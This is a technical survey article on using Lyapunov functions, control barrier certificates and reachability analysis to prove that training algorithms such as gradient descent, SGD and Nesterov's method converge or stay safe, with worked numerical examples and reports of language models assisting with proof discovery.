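# Control Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis for proving convergence and safety of learning algorithms

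## Learning as a system with states and inputs

Control theory studies systems whose state changes over time in response to inputs, such as an aircraft responding to its rudder or a reactor to its coolant valves. Most machine-learning algorithms fit this description. Training changes a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, step by step, and the data and a few settings determine each change. A learner can therefore be described as an update rule that maps the current state and an input to the next state. Over more than a century, control theorists have developed methods for proving that such a system settles at a chosen point or never enters a dangerous region, and many of these methods apply to training.

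*The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms, A Dissipativity Approach* (2022) traces this idea to the early 1970s, when the control theorist Tsypkin drew parallels between gradient-based algorithms and control systems. At about the same time, Willems extended classical stability theory to systems with inputs. More recently, *Optimization via a Control-Centric Framework* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order of design and analysis by starting from a stability condition and constructing optimisation algorithms that satisfy it.

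### The state and its update

Let w be the vector of parameters and f(w) the loss, a number that measures how badly the model with those parameters performs. The gradient ∇f(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, steps the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇f(w(t))

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. The state is w. As η shrinks, the steps blend into a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

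dw/dt = −∇f(w)

One unit of flow time corresponds to roughly 1/η steps of gradient descent, or about 100 when η = 0.01. Proofs tend to be shorter for the flow, but they do not automatically hold for gradient descent. On the loss f(w) = w²/2, the flow converges to zero from any starting point, while gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − η at each step and diverges once η exceeds 2.

A state has to hold everything the next step depends on. Polyak's heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent, so *On the connections between optimization algorithms, Lyapunov functions, and differential equations* (2023) stacks velocity and position into one state of twice the dimension. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts without seeing the true situation. The state is then a belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the actions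 and observations so far.

In plain gradient descent, control theorists often treat the gradient as the input, computed from the current parameters and fed back into the update. *A Tutorial on a Lyapunov-Based Approach to the Analysis of Iterative Optimization* (Van Scoy and Lessard, 2023) treats the gradient as the uncertain part of the system, which lets an analyst bound the algorithm's performance over a whole class of loss functions.

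### What can act on a learner

Some inputs are more interesting than the gradient. The controls in Mignacco and Mori's *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) are the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples used in each gradient estimate), the order of tasks, and the dropout rate (the share of a network switched off at random during training). *Controlled Optimization of Quadratic Functions in ℝⁿ* (2025) adds a control to the search direction. Gradient flow can move only along the gradient, but an extra term, in the simplest form dw/dt = −∇f(w) + u, lets it move in other directions.

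The training data can also be an input. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, treat the pre-training of a language model as a control system. The state is the model's parameters, and the control is a list of nonnegative weights, one per training example, that sum to one and stay fixed for the whole run. They used an approximate solution to select web text, trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on it, and measured about a twofold speed-up at the largest size. Andersson, Varga and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Descent Training*, change only the labels, adding to each one a correction recomputed from the network's current output. The order of the data is an input too. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Hacohen and Weinshall in which the order of the training data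 substantially changed how convolutional networks converged.

A disturbance is an input that the person running the training does not choose, such as gradient noise, a mislabelled example or poisoned data. Disturbances and controls can enter the equations in the same way. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use one set U of admissible inputs and interpret it as control actions in one problem and as disturbances in another. Poisoned data are a control input for the attacker and a disturbance for the trainer.

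### The least-squares learner

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, study a learner that is simple enough to compute by hand. The model predicts the number w·x from an input vector x. One example (x, y) arrives at each step, where y is the correct answer, and the learner takes a gradient step on the squared error (w·x − y)²/2:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t)·x − y)x

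The state is w and the input is the pair (x, y). Admissible inputs satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ R_x and |y| ≤ R_y. Without a bound on y, one extreme example could send w to any point. A teacher picks the examples to bring w to a target parameter w*. The teacher may be benign or an attacker, and w* need not minimise the loss on natural data. Lessard and colleagues warn that the problem is not trivial, because x appears twice in the update and multiplies w, which makes the system nonlinear.

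With a single parameter, R_x = R_y = 1 and η = 0.1, the update for nonzero x becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.1x²(y/x − w(t))

Each example pulls w towards y/x, the slope that fits it exactly, with a strength that depends on x². The example (1, 1) pulls w towards 1, while (0.5, 1) pulls it towards 2 at a quarter of the strength.

### Definitions

A learner in continuous time follows dw/dt = F(w, u), and a learner in discrete time follows w(t+1) = F(w(t), u(t)), with u in the admissible set U.

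A Lyapunov function belongs to a fixed algorithm, one with no input left to choose. It is a function V with V(w*) = 0 and V(w) > 0 everywhere else, such that

∇V(w)·F(w) < 0 for every w ≠ w*

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. Like energy in a system with friction, V keeps falling, and the state converges to w*. Proving convergence from every starting point also requires V to grow without limit far from w*.

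A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is the counterpart for a learner whose inputs are still open. For every w ≠ w* there must be some u in U with

∇V(w)·F(w, u) < 0

The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states this condition with ≤ 0, which is too weak to force convergence. In the least-squares learner, x = 0 is admissible and leaves w unchanged, so every V would satisfy the weaker condition at every state.

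A set C is forward invariant if no trajectory leaves it:

w(0) ∈ C implies w(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0

A barrier certificate proves that trajectories from a set of starting states never enter an unsafe set. In the version that Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, give for convex optimisation, it is a function B with B ≤ 0 on the starting states, B > 0 on the unsafe states, and

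∇B(w)·F(w, u) ≤ 0 for every w and every u in U

B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, so the state cannot reach a point where B is positive. For a learner that updates in discrete steps, it is enough that B(w) ≤ 0 implies B(F(w, u)) ≤ 0 for every u. If we can choose the inputs, this only needs to hold for some u for each such w. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses this version in discrete time, and the continuous-time control barrier function (CBF) is closely related. Some papers reverse the sign of B.

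The reachable set contains every state the system can be in at time t:

Reach_t(W₀) = { w(t) : w(0) ∈ W₀ and u(s) ∈ U for 0 ≤ s ≤ t }

Computing it exactly is rarely possible, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set R with

Reach_t(W₀) ⊆ R

The one-parameter learner shows why an over-approximation can be loose. From w = 1, one step can lead anywhere in the interval from 0.8 to 1.025. A cruder calculation rewrites the update as (1 − 0.1x²)w + 0.1xy, bounds the two terms separately and adds the bounds, which gives 0.8 to 1.1. This interval is wider because the calculation ignores that the same x appears in both terms. If an over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, no trajectory is in the unsafe set at that time. An overlap leaves it undetermined whether any trajectory reaches the unsafe set, because the over-approximation can contain unreachable points. For instance,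 1.05 lies in the cruder interval, but no single training example takes the learner there from w = 1.

The minimum time is the shortest time in which any admissible choice of inputs brings the learner from w₀ to the target:

T(w₀, w*) = min { t : w* ∈ Reach_t({w₀}) }

It is infinite if no choice ever does.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

These definitions answer different questions, and the difference lies mostly in the words "every" and "some".

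| Question | Starts and inputs | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this algorithm converge? | every start; the algorithm fixes the inputs | a Lyapunov function |
| Can it be made to converge? | every start; some choice of inputs | a CLF |
| Does it avoid a bad set? | every allowed start; every choice of inputs | a barrier certificate, or an over-approximation for all times that misses the set |
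| How soon can it arrive at one point? | one start; the fastest choice of inputs | the minimum time |

Suppose the one-parameter learner's data are fixed, with the example (1, 0.5) repeated forever. Then w(t+1) = 0.9w(t) + 0.05, so w converges to 0.5 from every start, and V(w) = (w − 0.5)² shrinks by 19 per cent a step. If a teacher can instead choose the data and wants w to converge to 1, repeating (1, 1) is one choice that works, and the distance from w to 1 shrinks by 10 per cent a step.

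Suppose the bad set is w ≥ 2, the learner starts at w = 0, and all admissible data are allowed. If every x has length exactly 1, no example can move w out of the interval [−1, 1], so the interval is forward invariant and B(w) = w² − 1 certifies that the learner is safe. If shorter inputs are allowed, the certificate fails because the example (0.5, 1) moves w from 1 to 1.025. Still shorter inputs can then push w past any bound, although going from 1 to 2 takes at least 60 steps.

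The minimum time from 0 to the target 1 depends on the same detail, but in the opposite direction. If shorter inputs are allowed, the best teacher reaches 1 in 22 steps. If every x has length 1, the minimum time is infinite, because each step closes at most a tenth of the gap. Repeating (1, 1) still converges to 1 but never reaches it, so a proof of convergence does not imply that the target is reached in finite time.

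Enlarging the set of admissible inputs can only make it harder to prove that every trajectory is safe and easier to reach a target. A bound on the data therefore makes it easier to certify the training but harder to steer it toward a target.

Alavi and colleagues make the same distinction for safety alone. They call a system robustly safe if every input sequence keeps it out of the unsafe set, and safely controllable if, from each initial state, at least one input sequence does. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) work backwards from a target set and distinguish the states that a controller can steer into it from the states that cannot avoid entering it.

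Andersson and colleagues define stability and reachability separately for neural-network training, taking the network's outputs on the training data as the state. Training is reachable if some finite sequence of altered labels can bring those outputs to any chosen values. It is not reachable if two training examples have identical inputs, because the network gives both the same output whatever their labels. Ordinary training can still converge if the duplicates have the same label.

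### Why prove anything without simulating it

Running the training many times cannot prove that a learning algorithm converges or stays safe. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) note in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that simulation is good at finding unexpected behaviour, but no set of runs covers all scenarios, so it gives no formal guarantee. Twenty training examples can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and different starting parameters or tampered labels add more scenarios.

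A Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate reduces a proof of convergence or safety over all training runs to an inequality about one state and one step. Checking the inequality doesn't require following a trajectory to its end or solving the equations of motion. If it holds at every state, the proof covers every order of the data and unlimited training time.

The hard part is finding the function. Alavi and colleagues recall that a robustly safe discrete-time system always has a barrier certificate, but no general procedure can be guaranteed to find one. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable. This is true even of linear discrete-time systems when their inputs are confined to a finite union of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and so on).

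The method used to find a certificate can be unreliable as long as the check is reliable. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, had language models guess barrier certificates for 100 small systems and passed the guesses to automated logic solvers, which either prove the inequalities or return a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, solved 41 of the systems from a single prompt, and 90 when it could consult similar solved cases and revise its guesses after a failed check.

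Those systems had between one and eight dimensions. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states, but they relied on monotonicity, which means that raising any state or input never lowers the next state. The larger language models of Gu and colleagues have over a billion parameters. Mignacco and Mori consider standard control methods often infeasible on a full parameter space, and instead work with a few summary quantities, such as the overlap between the network's weights and those of the model that generated the labels. For the simple networks they study, those quantities follow a closed set of differential equations in the limit of high-dimensional data.

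## Lyapunov functions that prove gradient descent converges

Two natural candidate Lyapunov functions for gradient descent are the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, f(w) − f*, and the squared distance from the parameters to a minimiser, ‖w − w*‖². How fast they fall, and whether they reach zero, depends on the shape of the loss.

### Convexity, strong convexity and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

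By the chain rule, the gap changes along the gradient flow dw/dt = −∇f(w) at the rate

d/dt (f(w) − f*) = −‖∇f(w)‖²

The loss therefore falls wherever the gradient is nonzero. This holds for any differentiable loss, but it does not show that the loss reaches f*, because the gradient also vanishes at saddle points and poor local minima. The squared distance changes at the rate

d/dt ‖w − w*‖² = −2∇f(w)·(w − w*)

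which can have either sign unless we assume more about f.

Suppose f is convex, meaning that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. Comparing the tangent plane at w with the value at w* gives ∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≥ f(w) − f*, so the squared distance falls at a rate of at least 2(f(w) − f*). It cannot fall below zero, which limits the gap's total over time to ‖w(0) − w*‖²/2. Since the gap never rises, its value at time t is no larger than its average up to then:

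f(w(t)) − f* ≤ ‖w(0) − w*‖² / (2t)

Convexity thus guarantees the lowest loss from every start, but slowly. Halving the bound takes twice as long each time.

A loss is μ-strongly convex if f(w) − (μ/2)‖w‖² is still convex, which means that f curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Then ∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖², and

‖w(t) − w*‖ ≤ e^(−μt) ‖w(0) − w*‖

There is now only one minimiser, and the parameters approach it exponentially fast.

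The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality gives an exponential rate without convexity. In the form that Upadhyaya, Das Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods*, use, it requires

f(w) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖² / (2μ) for every w

The gradient can then be small only where the loss is nearly minimal, so every critical point (a point with zero gradient) is a global minimum. Combined with the first equation above, the inequality implies that the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). It also bounds the total length of the parameters' path by √(2(f(w(0)) − f*)/μ), so the parameters converge to a minimiser.

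The PL inequality does not determine which minimizer the flow converges to. Take f(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², the squared error on a single training example with x = (1, 1) and y = 1. It satisfies the inequality with μ = 2, but every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The two components of the gradient are always equal, so training never changes w₁ − w₂. From (0, 0) the flow converges to (0.5, 0.5), and from (1, −1) it converges to (1.5, −0.5).

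### Discrete steps and the limit 2/L

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length and can overshoot. To control this, assume that f is L-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The loss then stays below a parabola:

f(w + d) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·d + (L/2)‖d‖²

Putting in the gradient step d = −η∇f(w) gives

f(w(t+1)) ≤ f(w(t)) − η(1 − Lη/2) ‖∇f(w(t))‖²

The factor η(1 − Lη/2) is positive exactly when 0 < η < 2/L, and it is largest at η = 1/L. At that step size, the PL inequality makes the gap shrink by a factor of at least 1 − μ/L per step. The squared distance leads to the same limit. For a convex L-smooth loss, ∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≥ ‖∇f(w)‖²/L, and therefore

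‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ ‖w(t) − w*‖² − η(2/L − η) ‖∇f(w(t))‖²

No constant step size above 2/L makes gradient descent converge for all such losses. On f(w) = Lw²/2, the parameter alternates between w(0) and −w(0) forever at η = 2/L and diverges for any larger η.

If the loss is also μ-strongly convex, each step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most

ρ = max{1 − ημ, ηL − 1}

as Cortild, Ketels and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, recall. The term 1 − ημ comes from slow progress along the flattest direction, and ηL − 1 from overshooting along the steepest. They balance at η = 2/(L + μ), where ρ = (L − μ)/(L + μ).

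*Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2026) gives the exact worst case for losses that are convex and L-smooth but not strongly convex. After n steps of size h/L, with h between 0 and 2, the gap between the loss and its minimum is at most (L/2)‖w(0) − w*‖² times the larger of 1/(1 + 2nh) and (1 − h)^(2n), and some loss attains this bound. After 100 steps of size 1/L, the multiplier is 1/201.

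### A rate is a worst case

The function f(w) = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) has μ = 1, L = 10 and its minimiser at the origin. A gradient descent step with step size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 − 10η.

| Step size | Factor on w₁ | Factor on w₂ | Steps to shrink the distance 1000-fold, worst start | Same, from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 66 | 1 (arrives exactly) |
| 2/11 | 9/11 | −9/11 | 35 | 35 |
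| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | never | never |

The step size 2/11 has the best guaranteed rate, but starting from (0, 1), it takes 35 steps to get close to a point that the step size 0.1 reaches in one step. A guaranteed rate is a bound for the slowest starting point, and convergence from a particular starting point can be much faster than the rate guarantees.

It also assumes that the step size is constant. A step of size 0.1 followed by one of size 1 reaches the origin from every start, because the first sets w₂ to zero and the second sets w₁ to zero, even though the second is five times the limit 2/L. Someone who knows the curvatures and can choose each step size separately therefore needs only two steps to reach the origin. With the best constant step size, it takes 35 steps to reduce the distance from the origin to a thousandth of its original value.

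Mixing short and long steps helps even when the curvatures are unknown. Altschuler and Parrilo's silver step-size schedule, which is fixed before training starts, reduces the gap on every smooth convex loss at the rate n^(−1.2716), compared with n^(−1) for a constant step. A proof has to analyze several steps together to show this gain. Ye and Liu proved in September 2026 that no schedule of nonnegative step sizes fixed in advance can achieve a better exponent. They had the idea of a loss function that bends the path of gradient descent and worked out the construction with OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra. Methods with momentum can converge faster, as Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method does with a rate of n^(−2).

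### Searching for the proof by computer

The factor 0.9 in the example holds for every loss with μ = 1 and L = 10, and the proof takes one line. Write e = w − w* for the error and g = ∇f(w) for the gradient. Strong convexity and smoothness together imply

(g − e)·(10e − g) ≥ 0

which says roughly that the curvature between w* and w lies between 1 and 10. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

0.81‖e‖² − ‖e − 0.1g‖² = 0.02 (g − e)·(10e − g) + 0.01 ‖g − e‖²

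Neither term on the right can be negative. The new error e − 0.1g is therefore at most 0.9 times as long as e.

The only step that takes ingenuity is finding the multiplier 0.02, and a computer can do that. The search for a nonnegative multiplier that leaves a remainder with no negative values is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Here the matrix is only 2 × 2. Lowering the target rate until the program has no solution gives the best rate this kind of proof can establish.

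Robust control theory contributed the idea of describing an unknown component, here the gradient, by quadratic inequalities that relate its input to its output. Integral quadratic constraints extend these inequalities over time, which helps in analyzing algorithms with memory, such as momentum methods.

In 2014, Drori and Teboulle introduced a different approach called performance estimation, which finds the largest error an algorithm can have after N steps on any loss in a given class. The algorithm uses the loss only at the points it visits, so the search over infinitely many functions can be replaced by a search over finite lists of points, values and gradients. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur later worked out exactly which lists can come from a smooth convex function. With those conditions, the search becomes a semidefinite program whose answer is exact when the dimension is high enough.

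However, each program covers only one value of N, and its size grows with N². AutoLyap, software by Upadhyaya and colleagues, instead searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases from one step to the next. The user specifies the class of losses, the algorithm and the kind of convergence. For an algorithm with fixed settings, the size of the program does not depend on the number of steps, but the resulting bound may no longer be the best possible.

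In *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization*, Yoon, Suh and colleagues (2026) start from an exact performance-estimation proof, which is often an unreadable sum of weighted inequalities, and regroup its terms into a Lyapunov function that decreases at each step. Experts had previously done this case by case, sometimes years after the original proof. The procedure recovered many known Lyapunov functions and produced four new proofs, including one for plain gradient descent.

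Language models now do much of the remaining work. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) describes AutoOPT, a system that first designs an algorithm numerically. A language model then proposes a formula for the algorithm and a convergence proof, which the proof assistant Lean checks. Using a laptop and a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription, the researchers found a new method for driving the gradient of a smooth convex loss to zero. After N steps, the squared gradient norm is at most ϖ⁴L²‖w(0) − w*‖²/(N + 1)⁴, where ϖ ≈ 2.622. The previous best bound was about 1.35 times as large.

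### Noise and the error it leaves behind

Large models train on gradients estimated from a few randomly chosen examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Suppose that each estimate is ∇f(w) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has an expected squared length of at most σ². When we expand the squared distance, the cross term averages out, and a strongly convex loss gives

E‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ ρ²‖w(t) − w*‖² + η²σ²

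Each step multiplies the squared error by ρ² and adds at most η²σ². This bound guarantees an expected decrease only while the squared distance exceeds η²σ²/(1 − ρ²). Closer to the minimiser, the noise can outweigh the contraction, so the parameters keep fluctuating around it. For small steps the remaining squared error is about ησ²/(2μ), so halving the step size halves this error but doubles the time needed to reach it. In the example, a step size of 0.1 leaves a squared error of at most 0.053σ², while the faster step size of 2/11 leaves 0.1σ².

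The remaining error disappears, and the expected squared distance to the minimiser goes to zero, if the step sizes tend to zero while their sum is infinite. Step sizes proportional to 1/t satisfy both conditions. Step sizes proportional to 1/t² have a finite sum, so the total movement can be too short to reach the minimiser.

*Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Method Using Large Stepsize for Smooth Strongly Convex Minimization* (2026) derives the best size for a single noisy gradient step on losses with μ = 1. Starting at distance R from the minimiser, the worst expected squared distance after one step of size η is exactly R²(1 − η)² + σ²η², as long as η is at most 2/(L + 1). The best step size is R²/(R² + σ²), or 2/(L + 1) if that is smaller. As the parameters approach the minimiser, R shrinks and so does the best step size.

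Grimmer and Shen (2026), in *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the problem for a whole schedule on smooth convex losses. Let step j have size h_j/L, with every h_j between 0 and 1.5, and let R_j be the sum of h_j and all later values. If the start is within a distance D of a minimiser, then

E[f(w(N))] − f* ≤ LD²/(2(1 + 2R₀)) + (σ²/2L) Σ h_j²/(1 + 2R_{j+1})

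and some loss with more than N parameters attains this bound. The first term is what remains of the initial error. In the sum, each step adds noise in proportion to h_j², and the steps after it damp that noise. Late steps have few steps after them to do the damping, so they should be short. The best schedule falls almost linearly, and its final error is about σD/√N. Once σ² exceeds roughly 0.385L²D²/√N, this steadily decreasing schedule is better than any other fixed schedule, so the long steps of the silver schedule no longer help. ChatGPT helped Grimmer and Shen to find the formulas and to turn a numerical certificate into a step-by-step proof.

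Both results assume a fixed bound on the noise everywhere. In SGD the noise comes from differences between examples, and it may grow with distance from the minimiser. Cortild and colleagues therefore assume only that every example's loss is smooth and convex, and measure the noise at the minimiser. Their Lyapunov function adds the past loss gaps to the squared distance from the minimiser and subtracts an allowance for the noise so far, so that the total falls in expectation. If one parameter vector fits every example perfectly, the noise at the minimiser is zero, and on strongly convex losses SGD with a constant step size below 2/L converges to the minimiser. Otherwise, at the step size 2/(L + μ), no bound that adds a noise term to a shrinking initial error can use the noise-free factor (L − μ)/(L + μ), although any slightly larger factor is possible.

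### Why neural networks need more

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex and need not satisfy the PL inequality. If it is L-smooth, adding up the descent inequality over N steps still gives

η(1 − Lη/2) Σ ‖∇f(w(t))‖² ≤ f(w(0)) − f*

so the gradient tends to zero. The loss may still get stuck. Consider f(w) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the loss of a two-layer network with one weight per layer, no activation function and one training example. Its gradient is (w₁w₂ − 1)(w₂, w₁), which vanishes at the origin, where the loss is 0.5. From (1, −1), gradient flow keeps w₂ = −w₁ and converges to the origin. The loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and never goes lower, even though it is zero at (1, 1).

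Almost any small disturbance would push training away from this saddle point, but a theorem that covers every starting point must account for it. There may also be no point to converge to, as with f(w) = e^(−w), where the gradient tends to zero while w grows without limit. The two-weight network has no single L because its curvature grows with the weights, so any safe step size has to depend on where training begins.

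Cheridito, Jentzen and colleagues (2021), in *A proof of convergence for gradient descent*, found a case where a complete proof is possible. Their network has one input, one output and a single hidden layer with any number of units:

N(x) = c + Σ v_j max(a_j x + b_j, 0)

The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the same constant α for all of them. The loss f(w) is the average of (N(x) − α)², and the parameter vector w collects c and all the v_j, a_j and b_j. Their Lyapunov function is

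V(w) = ‖w‖² + (c − 2α)²

To see why it works, note that doubling a_j and b_j doubles the output of a hidden unit, and so does doubling v_j. It follows that w·∇f(w) is the average of 2(N − α)(2N − c). The term (c − 2α)² contributes the average of 2(N − α)(c − 2α). In the sum, c cancels and leaves 4(N − α)², so that along the gradient flow

dV/dt = −8f(w)

V falls whenever the loss is positive, so no critical point has positive loss and the parameters stay bounded. Since V starts at V(w(0)) and cannot become negative, the loss at time t is at most V(w(0))/(8t). The squared norm ‖w‖² alone would not work as a Lyapunov function, because a bias c that starts near zero may have to grow to reach α.

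For gradient descent with discrete steps, Cheridito and colleagues prove that the loss converges to zero if the step size is at most (4‖w(0)‖ + 6|α| + 2)^(−2). With ‖w(0)‖ = 10 and α = 1, this limit is 1/2304. The cancellation relies on the target being constant, because a single bias can then supply the missing 2α, whereas shifting one parameter would not be enough if the target varied with x. Cheridito and colleagues proposed extending the proof to linear targets, then to piecewise linear ones, and eventually to all continuous targets.

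### Zero error with the wrong parameters

A proof that the loss converges may not show whether the parameters converge to a single point. For Nesterov's method, the convergence rate of the loss has been known since 1983, but whether the parameters also converge when there are many minimisers remained open until October 2025. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved that they do in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, with substantial help from ChatGPT in discovering the proof.

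The continuous-time version uses a known Lyapunov function that contains the distance to a chosen minimiser. Suppose the path kept returning close to two different minimisers, p and q. Jang and Ryu subtract the Lyapunov function for q from the one for p. The loss terms cancel, and the remaining terms imply that ‖w − p‖² − ‖w − q‖² converges. This difference is about −‖p − q‖² near p and +‖p − q‖² near q, so it can converge only if p = q.

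In adaptive control, where a controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while operating it, the parameters often converge to the wrong values. Boveiri, Mohajerin Esfahani and Khosravi (2025), in *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws*, illustrate the standard design with the system dz/dt = θ|z| + u. The controller has to bring z to zero without knowing θ. It keeps an estimate θ̂ and uses

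u = −θ̂|z| − z/2 and dθ̂/dt = z|z|

The Lyapunov function Q = ½z² + ½(θ̂ − θ)² then satisfies dQ/dt = −z²/2. This derivative does not depend on the estimation error θ̂ − θ, so Q stops decreasing when z is zero, even if the estimate is wrong. Barbalat's lemma is then used to show that z converges to zero.

The equations can be solved exactly for positive z, where z² + (θ̂ − θ + ½)² stays constant. Suppose θ = 1 and z starts at 1. The estimate then ends at about 1.618 whether it starts at 0 or at the correct value of 1. The controller succeeds in both cases, but in the second it moves the estimate away from the correct value.

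The same separation appears with neural networks. In *Accelerated Gradient Approach For Deep Neural Network-Based Adaptive Control*, Le, Patil and colleagues (2024) update all the weights of a deep network while it helps control a system with unknown dynamics. They prove that the tracking error, the difference between the actual and desired paths, goes to zero despite bounded disturbances, but the weights need not approach their ideal values. They also discuss an earlier method for linear systems whose only guarantee for the parameter errors is that they stay bounded.

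The missing ingredient is persistent excitation, which means that the inputs keep varying in every direction. For the least-squares learner, it requires a window length T and a constant δ > 0 such that

∫ (x(s)·d)² ds ≥ δ over every window of length T, for every unit vector d

Under this condition the parameters typically converge to their true values exponentially fast. Stabilising a machine makes the condition harder to meet. In the system above, the estimate is updated only from |z|, which the controller drives to zero. Engineers sometimes add a varying signal to keep the learning going, but Boveiri and colleagues note that this disturbs the behaviour being controlled.

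The training example x = (1, 1) fails the condition because it gives no information along the direction (1, −1). Alternating it with x = (1, −1) fixes this. With η = 0.1, each example removes 20 per cent of the error along its own direction, so w converges to the one point that fits both. If every input is (1, 1), no choice of labels can move the learner from (0, 0) to (1, 0), because every update changes both parameters by the same amount.

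## Choosing the update step with a control Lyapunov function

In the proofs so far, we started with an existing algorithm and looked for a function that decreases along its path. With a control Lyapunov function (CLF), the designer instead chooses the function V first, leaves the update open as an input u, and derives the algorithm by solving for a u that makes V decrease.

### From a function to a feedback law

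Control engineers developed this method for systems in which the input enters linearly:

dw/dt = F₀(w) + G(w)u

The drift F₀ is the motion when u = 0. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = q + p·u, where q = ∇V·F₀ and p = Gᵀ∇V

If p is nonzero, a large enough input in the direction −p makes V fall. If p is zero, the input has no effect on V and only the drift can lower it. With unlimited inputs, V is therefore a CLF exactly when q < 0 at every non-target state where p = 0.

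Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that some continuous rule u = k(w) stabilises such a system exactly when it has a smooth CLF for which small inputs suffice near the target. In 1989 Eduardo Sontag gave an explicit rule:

u = −p (q + √(q² + ‖p‖⁴)) / ‖p‖² where p ≠ 0, and u = 0 where p = 0

Substituting it gives dV/dt = −√(q² + ‖p‖⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target. Pointwise minimum-norm control instead uses the smallest input that makes V fall at a chosen rate ρ(w) or faster. That input is zero if the drift alone makes V fall that fast, and −p(q + ρ)/‖p‖² otherwise.

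The loss f(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2 has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. To steer the learner to the target parameter 0, we can add an input u to the gradient flow, so that dw/dt = w − w³ + u. Choosing V = w²/2 gives q = w² − w⁴ and p = w. At w = 0.5, the gradient term moves w away from the target. Sontag's formula gives u = −1, and the minimum-norm rule with ρ = w² gives u = −0.875. At w = 2, the gradient term already moves w towards the target at speed 6, so Sontag's formula adds only −0.32 and the minimum-norm rule adds nothing.

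Neither formula applies directly when the control input enters nonlinearly. For the least-squares learner, they apply when the teacher chooses only the labels y, but not when the teacher also chooses the input vectors x.

### Newton's method as a feedback law

Bhaya and Kaszkurewicz (2004), in *Iterative Methods as Dynamical Systems with Feedback Control*, applied this idea to methods for solving equations. Minimising a loss leads to the equation ∇f(w) = 0. Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. If the designer controls the velocity of the parameters directly, then dw/dt = u, there is no drift, and V = ‖g‖² changes at the rate

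dV/dt = 2g·Hu

If H is invertible, u = −αH⁻¹g makes this rate −2αV, so the gradient shrinks as e^(−αt). This is the continuous-time form of Newton's method. The choice u = −αHg also works and gives the rate −2α‖Hg‖².

In discrete time, the step size can be the control input, and the choice of control Lyapunov function V then changes the algorithm even when the step direction stays the same. Suppose each step follows the negative gradient −g of a quadratic loss whose Hessian H is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction). With V = ‖g‖², the step size that lowers V the most is g·Hg/‖Hg‖². With V = g·H⁻¹g, which is twice the gap between the loss and its minimum, the best step size is g·g/(g·Hg), the classical steepest descent rule. For f(w) = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) at the point (10, 1), these step sizes are 0.109 and 0.182.

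Bhaya and Kaszkurewicz derived the conjugate gradient method in a similar way, by letting the controller use its previous direction. They later expanded the approach into a book, *Control Perspectives on Numerical Algorithms and Matrix Problems* (2006). Most of the algorithms were already known, but Bhaya and Kaszkurewicz contributed a common procedure for deriving them.

### Ross's construction

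The control theorist Isaac Ross derived the system dw/dt = u differently in *An optimal control theory for nonlinear optimization* (2019). Ross treats the path of an algorithm as the solution of an optimal control problem whose objective is to minimise the loss f(w) at the end of the path. The condition for an optimal endpoint is then ∇f(w) = 0. Because the objective depends only on the endpoint, every path to a minimiser is equally good, and a CLF can be used to select one.

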